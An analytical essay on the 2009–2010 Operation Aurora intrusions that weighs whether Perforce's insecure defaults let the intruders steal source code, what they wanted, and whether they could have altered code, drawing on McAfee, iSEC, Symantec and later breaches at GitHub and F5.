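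Robertson's figures cover only servers that anyone on the internet could reach, whereas Aurora's intruders attacked from inside their victims' networks. He told SecurityWeek that a significant number of internal servers had the same insecure defaults, so an intruder already inside a company's network would probably be able to reach its code directly. This is nearly the situation McAfee described in 2010, but Robertson's survey could not measure it. Internal servers may be more secure than the ones he surveyed if companies that expose a server to the internet are more careless than average, or less secure if administrators take less care with a server that they think outsiders cannot reach.

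The survey makes it more plausible that some companies had badly secured Perforce servers in 2009, but it is much weaker evidence about Aurora's victims. Robertson carried it out more than fifteen years later, and percentages from thousands of servers cannot show how a particular victim had set up its server.

Perforce responded to Robertson's findings by disabling the "remote" account by default and publishing its 2025 guide. In April 2026 it also acknowledged the default configuration as a vulnerability. The entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-6043 Detail* (2026), covers every version before 2026.1. It describes how the defaults let strangers create accounts, list users, log in to accounts with no password and read code through the "remote" account. Perforce rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10, with a high risk to confidentiality and a low risk to integrity.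 The integrity rating looks too low, because Robertson had found accounts without passwords that let outsiders write to the repository.

In its *Important Security Announcement for P4 Users*, Perforce conceded that its earlier defaults were "no longer sufficient" and set out new ones for version 2026.1, scheduled for May 2026. The default security level becomes 4, which requires strong passwords and tickets and disables the "remote" account. The server no longer creates accounts for people who connect without one or lists users to people who have not logged in, and only a superuser can set an account's first password. The new defaults apply to new installations and upgrades, so customers who stay on an old version have to change the settings by hand.

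These changes address two of the four weaknesses that reporters had highlighted from McAfee's findings, anonymous account creation and user impersonation. The announcement does not list encrypted connections or a less powerful Windows account among the new defaults. Perforce's 2025 guide recommends encryption and advises administrators not to run the server as root, the Unix account with full privileges, but customers still have to make those changes themselves.

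## The view that the developers' own access was enough

The safer defaults of 2026 would have helped Aurora's victims only if the intruders had relied on the old defaults. Perforce replied in March 2010 that McAfee had not shown that they had. Stamos went further and said that the intruders had not needed to break into an SCM.

### Perforce's reply and Stamos's argument

Perforce complained that McAfee had tested a trial version with security turned off. That complaint is weaker than it seemed in 2010, because the ordinary product still required no passwords by default, according to the 2021 manual. Perforce's better argument came from Seiwald, who said the product's security was "not designed to stop attackers who breach a company's IT defenses" and can then pass for legitimate users. He said the company kept its own code in Perforce and used security software to protect itself.

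On this view, an SCM controls what each user may do, and the company running it must make sure nobody else uses that user's account. That division is fair if the server requires proof of identity. But if it requires no password, anyone who types an engineer's name counts as a legitimate user. Perforce's phrase therefore covers both an intruder at the engineer's own computer, whom the server could hardly distinguish from her, and an impostor at another computer, whom a password would have stopped.

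Stamos told CIO that the intruders had gained access to engineers' computers, which could already open the SCM. That is a reason to think the flaws were irrelevant. He was more worried about how much data they had reached from a small number of machines, since most engineers had "access to way more than they need".

Kurtz's description of the thefts is close to this view. GigaLaw's *Google's Chinese Hackers Stole Source Code, Firm Says* (2010) and Mark's *Source Code Likely Lifted in Google Attacks* (2010) both reported him as saying that the intruders had broken into the computers of employees with privileged access. If those employees were SCM administrators, the intruders would have had even less need to exploit Perforce's flaws.

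Kurtz and Stamos therefore agreed that the intruders came in through users' computers. They disagreed about whether the SCM's flaws then made the theft easier; CRN reported Kurtz saying that they did. Six months later, in Route Fifty's *How Google attacks changed the security game* (2010), Kurtz described the attacks as an example of what well-resourced hackers can do with social engineering, or tricking people into giving them access.

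Both men had investigated the intrusions, and both worked for companies that sold help with such problems. Stamos published his account two weeks before McAfee's paper and did not mention Perforce, so he did not write it to rebut McAfee, but he had worked with only some of the victims. He also wrote that every known attack had begun with a flaw in Internet Explorer or Adobe Acrobat, although Adobe said it had no evidence that the intruders had used a flaw in its Reader program. He may have been describing more than one group of intruders.

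### From the lure to the repository

Stamos found that the attacks generally followed seven steps, even though the victims were very different companies:

1. The intruder persuades an employee, often in an overseas office, to visit a malicious website. Social networks and chat programs seemed to be the preferred channels.
2. The website uses a browser flaw to install custom malicious software. Every victim that iSEC worked with had antivirus software across the company, and none of it stopped the initial attack.
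3. The malicious software contacts a control server, probably through a dynamic DNS address. This is an internet name that its owner can quickly point at a different machine, so the intruders could move their control servers before investigators caught up.
4. The intruder gains more rights on the company's Windows network, using administrator credentials left on the first machine. Many companies gave the local administrator account the same password on every computer, so credentials from one machine could open the others.
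5. He tries to reach an Active Directory server, which manages the accounts on a Windows network, and copy its password database. Some intruders installed software that waited for a network administrator to connect to the infected machine, then captured a scrambled form of the administrator's password that they could crack elsewhere.
6. He uses the cracked passwords to connect through the company's virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees work from outside the office, or creates a fake VPN user. He can then return without relying on his malicious software.
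7. He goes after whatever he wants at that particular company, which may be the source code in its repository.

By the time the intruder turns to the repository, he may hold the passwords of much of the company, which is a problem for any SCM that relies on the same passwords. *Secure the server*, a page of Perforce's current manual, explains that a server can check users against Active Directory. The index of Perforce's 2009.2 administrator's guide lists authentication by trigger, a script that can pass the password check to another system. At a company that had linked Perforce to Active Directory, the stolen passwords could have given the intruder valid Perforce logins.

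The intruder might not have needed a Perforce login. If Perforce ran on a Windows server that the network's administrators managed, anyone with an administrator's credentials could sign in to that server and copy the repository's files from its disk. A Unix server with its own accounts would have been harder to reach this way.

Stamos saw these steps across several cases, and not every intruder had to take them all. Google's intruders reportedly needed less than two days, which left little time to wait for an administrator to connect. They may have taken a shorter route from the first machine to the developers' computers.

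Most of Stamos's recommendations address the steps before intruders reached the repository. He advised companies to log DNS requests and investigate machines that made suspicious ones, since this had been the most effective way to track the intruders. He also recommended sending web traffic through proxies that inspect it and keep long-term records, and removing most employees' administrator rights on their own computers. He advised that network administrators log in only with smartcards, to make stolen passwords less useful, and that companies stop sharing local passwords between machines. He also suggested checking VPN servers for unfamiliar users.

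He suggested working out what each overseas office needed from the internal network and blocking the rest. At Google, that might have prevented a computer in China from reaching developers in Mountain View, unless the employee's work required it.

None of this advice involves changing an SCM's settings. The closest Stamos came was to tell companies to list their sensitive data and where they kept it, so that investigators would know which systems mattered most. This is consistent with the view that the intruders had already succeeded before they reached the repository.

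But Stamos's own conclusions give some support to McAfee's approach. He wrote that even most Fortune 500 companies could not assemble a security team with the range of skills needed, and that smaller companies were extremely unlikely to prepare properly on their own. If most companies cannot keep such intruders off their networks, they have more reason to protect the repository itself, though this only helps if the protection works against someone who already controls a developer's machine.

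### Would a hardened Perforce server have stopped the theft?

Suppose a company had changed every setting that McAfee and Perforce criticized or recommended changing, and had added alerts for unusual downloads and a second factor at login, such as a code from a phone. The table shows how each fix would affect an intruder who controls a developer's computer, if that developer can read the code the intruder wants.

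| Fix | Effect on this intruder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | None | He reads the files on her computer, after it has decrypted them |
| Strong passwords and tickets | Slows him | He has to record her password or wait until she has logged in |
| No anonymous accounts | None | He already has her account |
| Lower privileges for the server program | None | He asks the server only for files that she may read |
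| Narrow read permissions | Blocks access to other teams' code, but not hers | The server refuses him whatever it would refuse her |
| Download alerts | Records him, and may interrupt him if someone responds quickly | The alert comes after the copying has begun |
| Second factor at login | Slows him | He can use her session once she has logged in |

None of the fixes in the table keeps the intruder from reaching code that the developer uses every day. Some of that code is probably already in her working copy, where he can take it without contacting the server.

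A stronger login does not solve the problem. *There is Security level on Perforce* (2015), a blog post that reproduces part of Perforce's manual, explains that a server at security level 3 rejects passwords and accepts only tickets. But a user can display her ticket and give it to Perforce commands in place of a password, and an intruder on her computer can do the same until the ticket expires. If the server checks the second factor only when it issues the ticket, the intruder does not have to pass that check.

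Both measures are much more useful against an intruder who has cracked a developer's password and connects from another computer, perhaps through the VPN, because he has no ticket and cannot supply the second factor. Perforce can also restrict a user's permissions by the computer she connects from, so a stolen password would not work on an unfamiliar machine. Together these settings would force the intruder to take over the developer's own computer, as he reportedly did at Google.

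Narrow read permissions would do the most to limit the damage. The simplest Perforce setup lets every ordinary user read and change everything, but an administrator can restrict each person to particular files. An engineer working on a calendar program might be able to read only the calendar code and the shared code it depends on. An intruder on her machine could then copy those files but not the code that signs users in. To get that, he would have to find and compromise someone who worked on it.

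Narrow permissions would also best address Stamos's complaint that a few machines gave the intruders so much. They would probably not have protected Gaia, because the intruders seem to have directly targeted the people who wrote it. At a company where the intruders took over whichever engineer's machine they could reach, narrow permissions might have kept them from getting most of the code. But engineers could then no longer freely read and reuse one another's work.

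Running the server program with fewer rights, by contrast, was easy. The contents page of Perforce's administrator's guide for version 2006.2 lists a section on running the Unix server as an unprivileged user, and the preface to the 2009.2 guide says that Perforce needs no special system permissions. Companies had little reason not to do this, but it would have made no difference to an intruder who used the server as an ordinary developer does.

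Download alerts are hard to set well because a developer who starts on a new computer may copy her whole project in an hour, which looks much the same as an intruder copying it. Alerts are better at catching someone who copies hundreds of projects that the account's owner has never opened.

Even then, the response may come too late. In May 2026 an attacker broke into the internal repositories of GitHub, one of the most widely used services for storing source code. According to GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026), the attack involved one employee's device and a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. GitHub detected and contained the compromise of the device on 18 May, but the attacker had already copied internal repositories. The attacker claimed to have about 3,800 of them, a figure GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own investigation.

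The security company Sophos reported that the attacker used stolen credentials to copy the repositories. Nothing in GitHub's account suggests that he needed a flaw in the repository software, and GitHub presumably knew how to configure its own product. The case supports both of Stamos's points, since compromising a developer's machine was enough to get in and gave very broad access. GitHub was still investigating on 26 May, so this reading is provisional. The case shows that this route works, but it cannot establish that the Aurora intruders took it.

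This reasoning applies only if the intruder controlled a developer's machine. If he controlled only the computer of someone with no access to the code, a hardened server would have forced him to gain a developer's access first.

### What most likely let the intruders in

The evidence favours Stamos's view. McAfee, iSEC and Perforce had different commercial interests, but all three described intruders who reached the code through people who could already read it.

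The case is strongest for Google, because Markoff's source described the intruders taking over developers' computers before they reached the repository. It is weaker for the other victims that lost code. Nobody has named them, and at some of them the intruders may have started from a machine with no access to the SCM.

Stamos's argument also shows only that the intruders could have managed without Perforce's flaws. An intruder with an engineer's account might still have used a flaw to become a superuser and read code that the engineer could not. This would have been useful at a company that limited which code each engineer could read, but Stamos's remark about engineers' excessive access suggests that few of the victims he saw did so. The flaws may have saved the intruders some effort in places, but no public evidence shows that they did.

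### How the unproven version spread

Many later accounts have nevertheless treated Perforce's flaws as the hackers' way in. *Operation Aurora Part 2*, a podcast episode from the security company Cybereason, said that "even just one or two" of the many holes had helped the hackers take significant code from 35 major companies. Kurtz had claimed only that several companies lost code, and 35 is roughly the number of targets the press reported. The host then said that nobody knew what the hackers had taken.

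The same episode described the route Stamos thought the intruders had used. The host compared the SCM to a bank vault whose combination every employee knows, and said the hackers could have got in by sending deceptive messages to individual employees. He blamed this on Perforce's default configuration. But under any configuration, an intruder who controls an employee's computer can reach the code she needs for her work.

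The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) called this only likely, and gives no evidence for that judgement in its entry on Aurora. The entry is part of CNCF's *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises*, to which anyone can propose additions. The catalogue's main list classes Aurora as a "watering-hole attack", in which attackers infect a website that their targets already visit. That label does not fit the entry's own explanation or the reports that the intruders sent links to their targets.

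CNCF collects these cases to help people learn from the patterns and develop better practices, so the mistake could affect how companies protect themselves. A company that relied on the Aurora entry might fix its Perforce server and do nothing about its developers' computers.

The stronger version probably spread because McAfee published its account of the intrusions and its list of flaws in the same paper, with Perforce as the example. A reader could easily assume that the flaws explained the intrusions. Stamos's objection appeared in only a few lines of a news report.

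### What would settle it

The victims' server logs could settle much of the question. Perforce could already log file access in 2009. Its 2006.2 guide has a section on this, and its 2009.2 guide covers an audit log, which can show which account copied which file, when, and from which address. Kurtz told CIO that most companies did little logging around their source code, so some victims may never have had these records.

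If the log showed a developer's account copying code from her usual computer, that would support Stamos's view. A new account, or an ordinary account that had gained superuser rights, would suggest that the intruders had used the weaknesses McAfee described. A developer's account connecting from an unfamiliar computer would be harder to interpret, because the intruder might have cracked her password or the server might not have asked for one. Investigators would need the server's settings from the time to tell which.

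The log would also not record files taken from a developer's working copy, and an intruder with system-level rights on the server could have edited it. A copy stored on another machine would be more reliable. Stamos recommended collecting logs centrally, but his minimum list did not include SCM logs. A company that kept only what he listed could have traced an intruder's movements between machines without learning which files he copied from the repository.

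A victim's forensic report could fill some of these gaps by combining the server's records with an examination of the developers' computers. Investigators could search those computers for stolen tickets or passwords and for signs of an attack on Perforce. McAfee and iSEC may have seen such evidence, but neither published it, and no victim is known to have released a report of this kind. Even a thorough report would answer the question for only one company, and the intruders may have reached the code differently at the others.

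## The view that the intruders came to steal code

Most investigators assumed that the intruders came to copy code. A thief can use source code to build a competing product, to look for flaws in software that other people run, or to learn how a system such as Google's sign-in program controls access. But Google put more emphasis on the email of Chinese human rights activists. If the intruders mainly wanted to watch people, they may have taken the code to help them do so, or only incidentally.

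### What a thief can do with source code

The argument that the intruders wanted source code to copy products comes mainly from McAfee, whose vice president for threat research, Dmitri Alperovitch, had investigated Aurora. *Revealed*, his 2011 paper about a separate spying operation, listed source code among the secrets that intruders had been taking from mostly Western companies for five or six years. He warned that if anyone used even a fraction of the stolen data to build better products, whole countries could lose growth and jobs, but he also wrote that what was happening to the data was "still largely an open question".

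There is little evidence that the intruders came to steal code in 2009. No investigator who spoke publicly about Aurora named a product built from the stolen code. Google wrote its programs to run in its own data centres, so a competitor would have needed much more than the code to offer the same service.

The search engine's source code would have been the most attractive thing to copy. Nakashima (2013) wrote in the *Washington Post* article *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* that Google had admitted the theft of this code in its January 2010 blog post. The post mentions only "intellectual property", so this is probably a mistake.

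Stolen code is more obviously useful for finding flaws. Attackers value zero-days, flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about, because no patch exists for them. Once the maker releases a patch, as Microsoft did for the Internet Explorer flaw used in Aurora, attackers have to find another.

An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought this motive explained the choice of victims. The analyst's *More detail surfaces about the attack on Google*, written the day after Markoff's article on Gaia, suggested that the intruders targeted Adobe to find weaknesses in Flash and Acrobat, and antimalware companies to learn how to get past their products. The analyst presented this as a personal theory and gave no evidence for it.

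The same analyst argued that Gaia's code was worth far more than the passwords of a few thousand users, because it would reveal the weaknesses of the whole system. The source code was also especially valuable because Gaia ran on Google's own servers, so outsiders had no copy of the finished program to take apart, as they did with Flash.

Rodney Joffe of Neustar, an internet infrastructure company, told Markoff that understanding Gaia's algorithms could greatly help an attacker looking for weak points. Independent experts thought the intruders might find flaws Google had missed, though Markoff described the possibility as faint. Google knew someone had taken the code, and it could fix Gaia on its own servers without waiting for customers to install a patch.

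The best evidence that the intruders wanted this particular program is still Markoff's unsourced detail that they knew its developers' names.

### Why a list of unfixed bugs can be worth more than the code

Kurtz thought the most valuable target was a company's record of known bugs. He told Markoff that reaching the repository "where the bugs are housed before they are patched" was "the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow".

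Someone who steals only the code of a large program still has to find a flaw in it. He may have to read hundreds of thousands of lines, and most of the mistakes he finds will be useless to him. With a bug report, he can skip much of this work. Engineers need to know where a fault is and what triggers it in order to fix it, so the report usually includes both, and sometimes how dangerous the fault is.

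For example, suppose a company that makes office software discovers that a document with a very long title crashes its program, and that an attacker could use the crash to take over the computer. The company needs time to write and test a fix, and customers need time to install it. Until they do, a thief who has the company's report of the flaw can attack them without understanding the rest of the program.

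Many companies keep bug reports in a separate database, so an intruder who reaches the repository may not get them. But the repository can reveal the same flaws, because engineers often submit a fix some time before customers receive it, and the change shows which lines were wrong.

A bug report loses most of its usefulness to a thief once customers have installed the fix, but a thief can search stolen code for new flaws for years. Having both is most useful, because the thief can check whether the programmers made the reported mistake elsewhere in the code.

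Kurtz described what intruders could gain and did not claim that the Aurora intruders had taken bug records. Alperovitch listed bug databases among the stolen data, but he was writing about many intrusions and did not say which companies had lost their bug databases.

### The Elderwood group

If the intruders wanted code in order to find flaws in it, they might later have had an unusually large supply of zero-days, and Symantec believed that they did. *The Elderwood Project* (O'Gorman and McDonald, 2012) describes a group that Symantec had followed since the attack on Google and named after a variable in the attackers' code.

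Symantec's researchers attributed eight zero-days to the group. One was the Internet Explorer flaw from Aurora, three dated from 2011 and four from 2012. Five were in Adobe Flash Player and three were in Microsoft software. Symantec counted only about eight serious zero-days used by all attackers in 2011, so the group may have accounted for more than a third of them. In 2012 it used three within 30 days. As soon as one became known, the next appeared, which suggests that the group kept some in reserve.

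In Symantec's *Elderwood Project*, O'Gorman and McDonald thought it likely that the attackers had either obtained the source code of some widely used programs or thoroughly reverse-engineered them, working out how the programs functioned without the source code. They did not say which was more probable. Symantec wrote in a blog post about the research that reverse engineering would be a large undertaking and that source code would "substantially" reduce the work. Symantec's Eric Chien said that source code would give the attackers a "jumpstart", according to a press report carried by MacSurfer.

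Symantec also considered whether the group might have bought its zero-days. Orla Cox, a security operations manager at the company, thought the group was finding them itself, according to Silicon UK's *Google Hackers Exploit Eight Zero-Days To Hit Defence Firms*.

Some facts fit the idea that code stolen in Aurora supplied these flaws. Adobe announced an intrusion on the same day as Google, and before the group used any of its five Flash flaws, the Forrester analyst had guessed that the intruders wanted to find such flaws. But Adobe never confirmed losing code in 2009, and Flash was on so many computers that attackers had good reason to study it with or without the source code.

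The Microsoft flaws fit the idea less well. The intruders got in through the Internet Explorer flaw, so it cannot have come from code they stole once inside, though it could have come from an earlier theft. Microsoft later disputed that the campaign had compromised its servers. If Microsoft was right, the group probably obtained three flaws in Microsoft's software without stealing the company's code, and it could have done the same with Flash.

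Symantec's blog post described the group's supply of zero-days as seemingly unlimited, but the paper lists eight over less than three years. A well-funded team might have found that many by reverse engineering alone.

The link between Elderwood and Aurora is uncertain. It rests partly on the fact that Hydraq, the malicious program used in Aurora, was disguised in the same way as programs that the attackers delivered through two of the 2012 flaws. O'Gorman and McDonald acknowledged that they had not conclusively connected the 2012 flaws with those of 2011.

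The security firm Trail of Bits tracked the same tools and also connected them with Aurora, but its *Elderwood and the Department of Labor Hack* (2013) described them as developed "by or for" the Aurora group, which leaves open whether the group made them itself. A year later, Symantec's *How Elderwood Platform Fueling 2014's Zero-Day Attacks* described Elderwood as a set of flaws packaged so that attackers without technical skills could use them. Paganini (2014), in *Elderwood Platform is still providing Zero-Day exploits*, took this to mean that a group behind the platform was still active and supplying zero-days.

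If one supplier served several groups, the attackers who used a Flash flaw in 2012 may not have been the people who broke into Google or Adobe. The Elderwood evidence therefore only modestly supports the view that the Aurora intruders stole code to find flaws.

### The view that the intruders were watching people

In January 2010, Google described a different aim, calling access to the activists' Gmail accounts "a primary goal" of the attackers. This judgement deserves weight because Google's investigators could examine the company's own systems, though Google's wording allows for other goals.

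However, Google was also explaining why it would no longer censor its search results in China. In March, Google (2010) again gave the attacks and the surveillance they had uncovered as reasons for that decision. Theft of code would have been a weaker reason, so Google had some incentive to emphasise the activists.

The separate break-ins to other activists' accounts show that somebody was watching activists, but not that the same people stole the code.

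In April 2013, Dave Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, suggested that the intruders had been looking for spies rather than dissidents. He told a conference that they had searched for accounts Microsoft was monitoring under court orders. If China found one of its agents among those accounts, it would know that the Americans had discovered him. Aucsmith called this "brilliant counterintelligence". According to Corbin (2013), in *'Aurora' Cyber Attackers Were Really Running Counter-Intelligence*, Microsoft's analysis had found that the hackers' motive had little if anything to do with human rights. Aucsmith said the attempt on Microsoft had failed, according to Dark Reading's *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*.

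A month later, Nakashima reported that Google's intruders had reached a similar store of information. Current and former US officials told her that it was a database covering thousands of court orders for surveillance of email accounts, including classified ones aimed at foreign spies. Google declined to comment.

SC Magazine's *Google hackers wanted to know which Chinese intel operatives were being watched* noted that Aucsmith's remarks appeared to corroborate this report. By then, however, he had backed away from the remarks, telling *The Washington Post* that he had not meant to cite "any specific Microsoft analysis or findings about motive or attacks".

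Only the officials' account remains, and the officials did not know how much the hackers had learned from the database. An FBI assessment found no damage to national security. The FBI and Google had spent months arguing over whether the bureau could see Google's technical logs, and Nakashima did not report how the argument ended. The officials may therefore have inferred the motive from what the database contained, without knowing what the intruders had searched for.

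The officials also told her that the hackers had been inside Google's servers for at least a year. This is consistent with Markoff's account if the two-day raid on Gaia came near the end of a much longer intrusion. A year inside Google would help explain how the intruders knew who had written Gaia, and would have given them time to pursue more than one goal.

### Whether both aims fit one intrusion

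An intruder who has taken over a company's network can look for both email and code, often with the same stolen passwords. Getting in is the hard part, so looking for both takes little extra work.

The Gaia code might also have served both aims. Someone who understood how Google signed users in might have found a way into chosen accounts without their owners' passwords. Google believed the intruders had failed to read the activists' messages, and that failure would have given them a reason to study the sign-in program. But nobody has reported whether they went after Gaia before or after trying the accounts, so this remains a guess.

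O'Gorman and McDonald found that the Elderwood group most often attacked suppliers to the defence industry, followed by human rights and other non-governmental organisations. One of the flaws it exploited in 2012 appeared almost exclusively in attacks on these organisations. They also suggested that the group divided its work, with skilled researchers preparing the attacks and less technical operators choosing targets and searching their networks. In such a group, stolen code could help the researchers find flaws that the operators then used to spy on activists.

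The Brickstorm campaign, which investigators named after its main malicious program, is a better-documented example. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had been responding to these intrusions in the United States since March 2025. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) described intruders who logged in to companies' internal code stores with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories. Stamos described a similar route in 2010.

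The same intruders read the email of selected people through applications that could open any mailbox in a company. Some of these people were developers and system administrators, whose messages might have helped the intruders reach more code. Others worked on matters of economic or espionage interest to China. Mandiant's Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that at some organisations, including legal ones, the intruders searched the email of "very specific individuals".

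Mandiant did not connect Brickstorm to Aurora, which happened more than fifteen years earlier, but Brickstorm shows that one campaign can seek both email and code. Evidence that Aurora's intruders wanted activists' email is therefore not evidence that they had no interest in code.

### The theft of code from F5

In October 2025, the American technology company F5 disclosed an intrusion that closely matched Kurtz's warning. F5 makes the BIG-IP products, which direct and protect traffic to an organisation's applications. Its customers include 85% of the Fortune 500, according to Claims Journal (2025), so a flaw in BIG-IP could expose many networks at once.

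F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August and disclosed it on 15 October, after the US Justice Department determined that a delay was warranted. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), the intruders reached the systems where the company developed BIG-IP and where its engineers kept their shared knowledge. They copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about vulnerabilities F5 was still working on. Some files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their products.

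The intruders thus had the combination of code and unfixed bugs that an attacker would most want. F5 said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let an attacker run commands remotely. But its *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) acknowledged that some of the flaws were of high severity, and urged customers to install the fixes as soon as possible.

F5 described the access as "long-term" and "persistent" without giving dates. It told customers the hackers had been in its network for at least 12 months, according to SecurityWeek. People briefed by the company told Claims Journal that the intrusion began in late 2023, which would mean it lasted more than a year and a half. They said the hackers got in through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against the company's own advice to customers.

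One of these people said the hackers did almost nothing for more than a year after settling in, and described this as a tactic for outlasting a company's logs. Mandiant found that the Brickstorm intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average, often longer than victims kept the logs that would have shown how the intruders got in.

F5 reported a theft but found no evidence that anyone had modified its source code or the systems that build and release its products. Two outside security firms that it had hired, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed this assessment and supported it, though they could not have examined records that no longer existed. This is still much stronger evidence than any Aurora victim published.

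Investigators were also more confident about the motive than their predecessors were in 2010. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the stolen code could help the intruders find flaws by reading it or by running the program and watching how it behaved, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). Mandiant reported that the hackers behind Brickstorm searched technology companies' stolen code for bugs, then used the bugs to break into those companies' customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). John Hultquist of Google told CyberScoop that stolen code could become "basically a skeleton key" to a technology.

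The connection between these hackers and F5 comes from unnamed people. F5 sent its customers a guide to finding Brickstorm but noted that the guide was not specific to F5. Lowenstein Sandler's *BRICKSTORM Malware Campaign Update* reports that American and Canadian agencies attributed Brickstorm to Chinese state-sponsored hackers in December 2025. A Chinese official had called the claim that China was behind the F5 intrusion groundless.

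An unfixed bug can be more useful to a thief than its severity rating suggests, as another BIG-IP flaw shows. In an October 2025 advisory, F5 described it as a flaw that could only interrupt a service, according to Field Effect's *CISA adds updated F5 BIG‑IP APM vulnerability to the KEV catalog* (2026). In March 2026, F5 concluded that the flaw could let an attacker run commands remotely and confirmed that attackers had used it, according to The Hacker News' *F5 BIG-IP APM Exploitation* (2026). F5 raised its severity score from 8.7 to 9.3 out of 10. Someone who had studied the source code might have noticed the greater danger before F5 did.

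No public evidence connects this flaw to the theft. F5 attributed the change to "new information" without elaborating, and attackers could have learned about the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix.

### Which motive best fits Aurora

The choice of victims can indicate a motive. Alperovitch argued in a 2011 paper that hackers who targeted Olympic committees were probably working for a state, because they probably had nothing to gain commercially. Aurora's victims suggest more than one motive. Google wrote in January 2010 that the targets included internet, finance, technology, media and chemical companies. Chemical companies have trade secrets, but they hold few activists' email accounts, and other companies do not usually depend on their software. Google did host activists' accounts, and Adobe and Juniper sold products that many other organisations used.

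This approach is limited because several of the named companies never confirmed a break-in and different groups may have attacked different victims. The intruders also may not always have wanted code. Akamai had plenty of it, so the data they failed to find there was probably something else.

The most plausible reason to steal code from the software companies is to find flaws in it. This explains why intruders would want Adobe's or Juniper's code better than a plan to copy their products does, and the Brickstorm campaign shows that hackers do steal code to find flaws. But no one has publicly traced a zero-day to code stolen in Aurora.

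At Google, the evidence for surveillance is at least as strong as the evidence for code theft, because Google's investigators identified surveillance as a primary goal. The theft of Gaia fits that goal, but it would also make sense for an intruder who only wanted to understand Google's security.

Knowing what happened to the Gaia code afterwards might settle the question, but public accounts follow it only as far as Rackspace. Investigators traced the attacks to computers at two campuses in China, but acknowledged to Markoff that the true origin might have been concealed.

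## The view that they might have altered code

The intruders needed only to copy data to read activists' email or search code for flaws. But some investigators worried that they might also have altered code, because they had taken over the computers of developers who could change it.

The intruders could have altered code if they had gained the necessary permissions, and the evidence that they had is fairly good. No one has published evidence that they meant to alter code or that they did.

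### What McAfee and Markoff claimed

According to CIOL, Kurtz said on 3 March 2010 that the attackers could have changed source code without the companies' knowledge, perhaps adding functions that would let them spy on computers running the software. CRN paraphrased him more strongly, as saying that intruders who got into an SCM had an "unchecked ability" to take, alter or add code.

The intruders could have altered code unchecked only where a developer could submit a change without anyone else's approval. Kurtz did not say how many of the victims allowed this.

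Kurtz did not claim that the intruders planned to alter anything. Six months later, when an interviewer for Route Fifty asked him about long-term damage, he wondered whether someone would build a competing product or look for more vulnerabilities in the stolen code. He did not mention altered code. One answer in an interview is weak evidence, but if he had seen signs of planned tampering, this was an obvious time to mention them.

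Markoff wrote that the attackers "might have intended" to put a secret back door into Gaia and install it in dozens of Google's data centres, which he called one of the most alarming possibilities. He did not attribute this suggestion to the person with direct knowledge of the investigation, and the independent security specialists he consulted stressed that doing so would have been "remarkably difficult".

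Kurtz said that investigators had found no evidence that anyone had changed code. Mark reported the same remark the next day. No victim has since publicly reported a code change that it traced to the Aurora intruders.

### What a back door in Gaia would have taken

The specialists were doubtful mainly because Google already knew about the theft. An intruder would have faced several other obstacles, and outsiders know little about most of them.

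The intruder would first have had to write a back door that worked with the rest of Gaia, let him in when he wanted and looked harmless to anyone reading it. Little about the program was public, so he could hardly have prepared the code in advance. Doing all this during a raid of less than two days seems unlikely. He might instead have copied Gaia's code, studied it elsewhere and come back, in which case the theft would have been the first stage of an alteration. If the hackers had been inside Google for at least a year, as the officials Nakashima cited said, they may also have had more time than the two-day figure suggests.

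Next, he would have had to submit the change to the repository under a developer's name, which was probably the easiest step. Kurtz told The Washington Times that the attack targeted "engineers and quality assurance developers", and people who write a program normally have permission to change it. Markoff's loosely worded statement that the intruders gained control of the repository also suggests that they could do this.

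If Google required a second engineer to approve changes to Gaia, an intruder altering the code would also have needed that approval. Markoff did not describe Google's review rules, but he reported that the intruders reached the computers of a group of developers. Someone who controls two of those computers may be able to submit a change from one and approve it from the other. An intruder could also edit the files in a developer's working copy and wait for her to submit them with her own work. The reviewer would then see a change from the right person at a normal time, and would have to notice that one part did not belong. The developer might notice first, since an SCM can show her every line that differs from the repository.

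Any planted code would then have had to compile, pass Google's tests and survive later edits by other engineers. Tests are a weak defence against a careful back door. A test of a sign-in program might check that the right password works and a few wrong ones fail, but no ordinary test will try the one long secret value that opens the back door. The intruder could instead have tampered with the build system and left the repository alone, but neither Google nor Markoff reported whether anyone had reached the build machines.

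Once the change was in an official release, Google would have installed it in its data centres. Without a release, the intruder would have had to break into the servers there, probably with stolen administrator credentials. Stamos's paper, which NCC Group hosts, mentions that possibility, but nobody has reported that it happened with Gaia.

Finally, the back door had to stay hidden. Google detected the intrusion in mid-December, the same month as the raid on Gaia, so a change made during the raid would have been recent when the investigation began. Engineers could have read every change to Gaia since the start of December, or rewritten its most important parts. The specialists' argument is therefore convincing for Gaia, but less so for other Google code, because Google's staff may not have known which programs to check.

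The argument is weakest for other companies. Kurtz told Route Fifty that many of them did not know of the attack until Google told them. An intruder at one of those companies might have altered code months before anyone began to look, and its engineers would have had no reason to be suspicious.

### Why finding no changes proved little

Kurtz spoke less than two months after Google announced the attack, while investigations were still under way. Greg Hoglund, founder of the security company HBGary, said in early 2010 that the attack was still in operation and had affected many more than the 30 companies then acknowledged, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers find 'markers' associated with authors of Aurora malware*. Investigators who were still trying to remove intruders from networks had probably not read much source code. McAfee did not say how many companies' code had been checked,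 or how.

The more likely a search is to find altered code, the stronger the evidence that none exists when it finds nothing. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone altered a company's code. If his search would find an alteration nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would find one only two times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but the searches in early 2010 were probably closer to the second case.

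Poor records were one reason for the view that the intruders might have altered code. Kurtz said that source code systems were "underprotected and not very well monitored", according to LinuxSecurity's *Google hackers stole source code, researchers*. To tell an intruder's change from a developer's, investigators needed both the SCM's record of changes and a record of which computer the account had connected from. Where the server accepted any user name without a password, the name on a change was weak evidence of who had made it.

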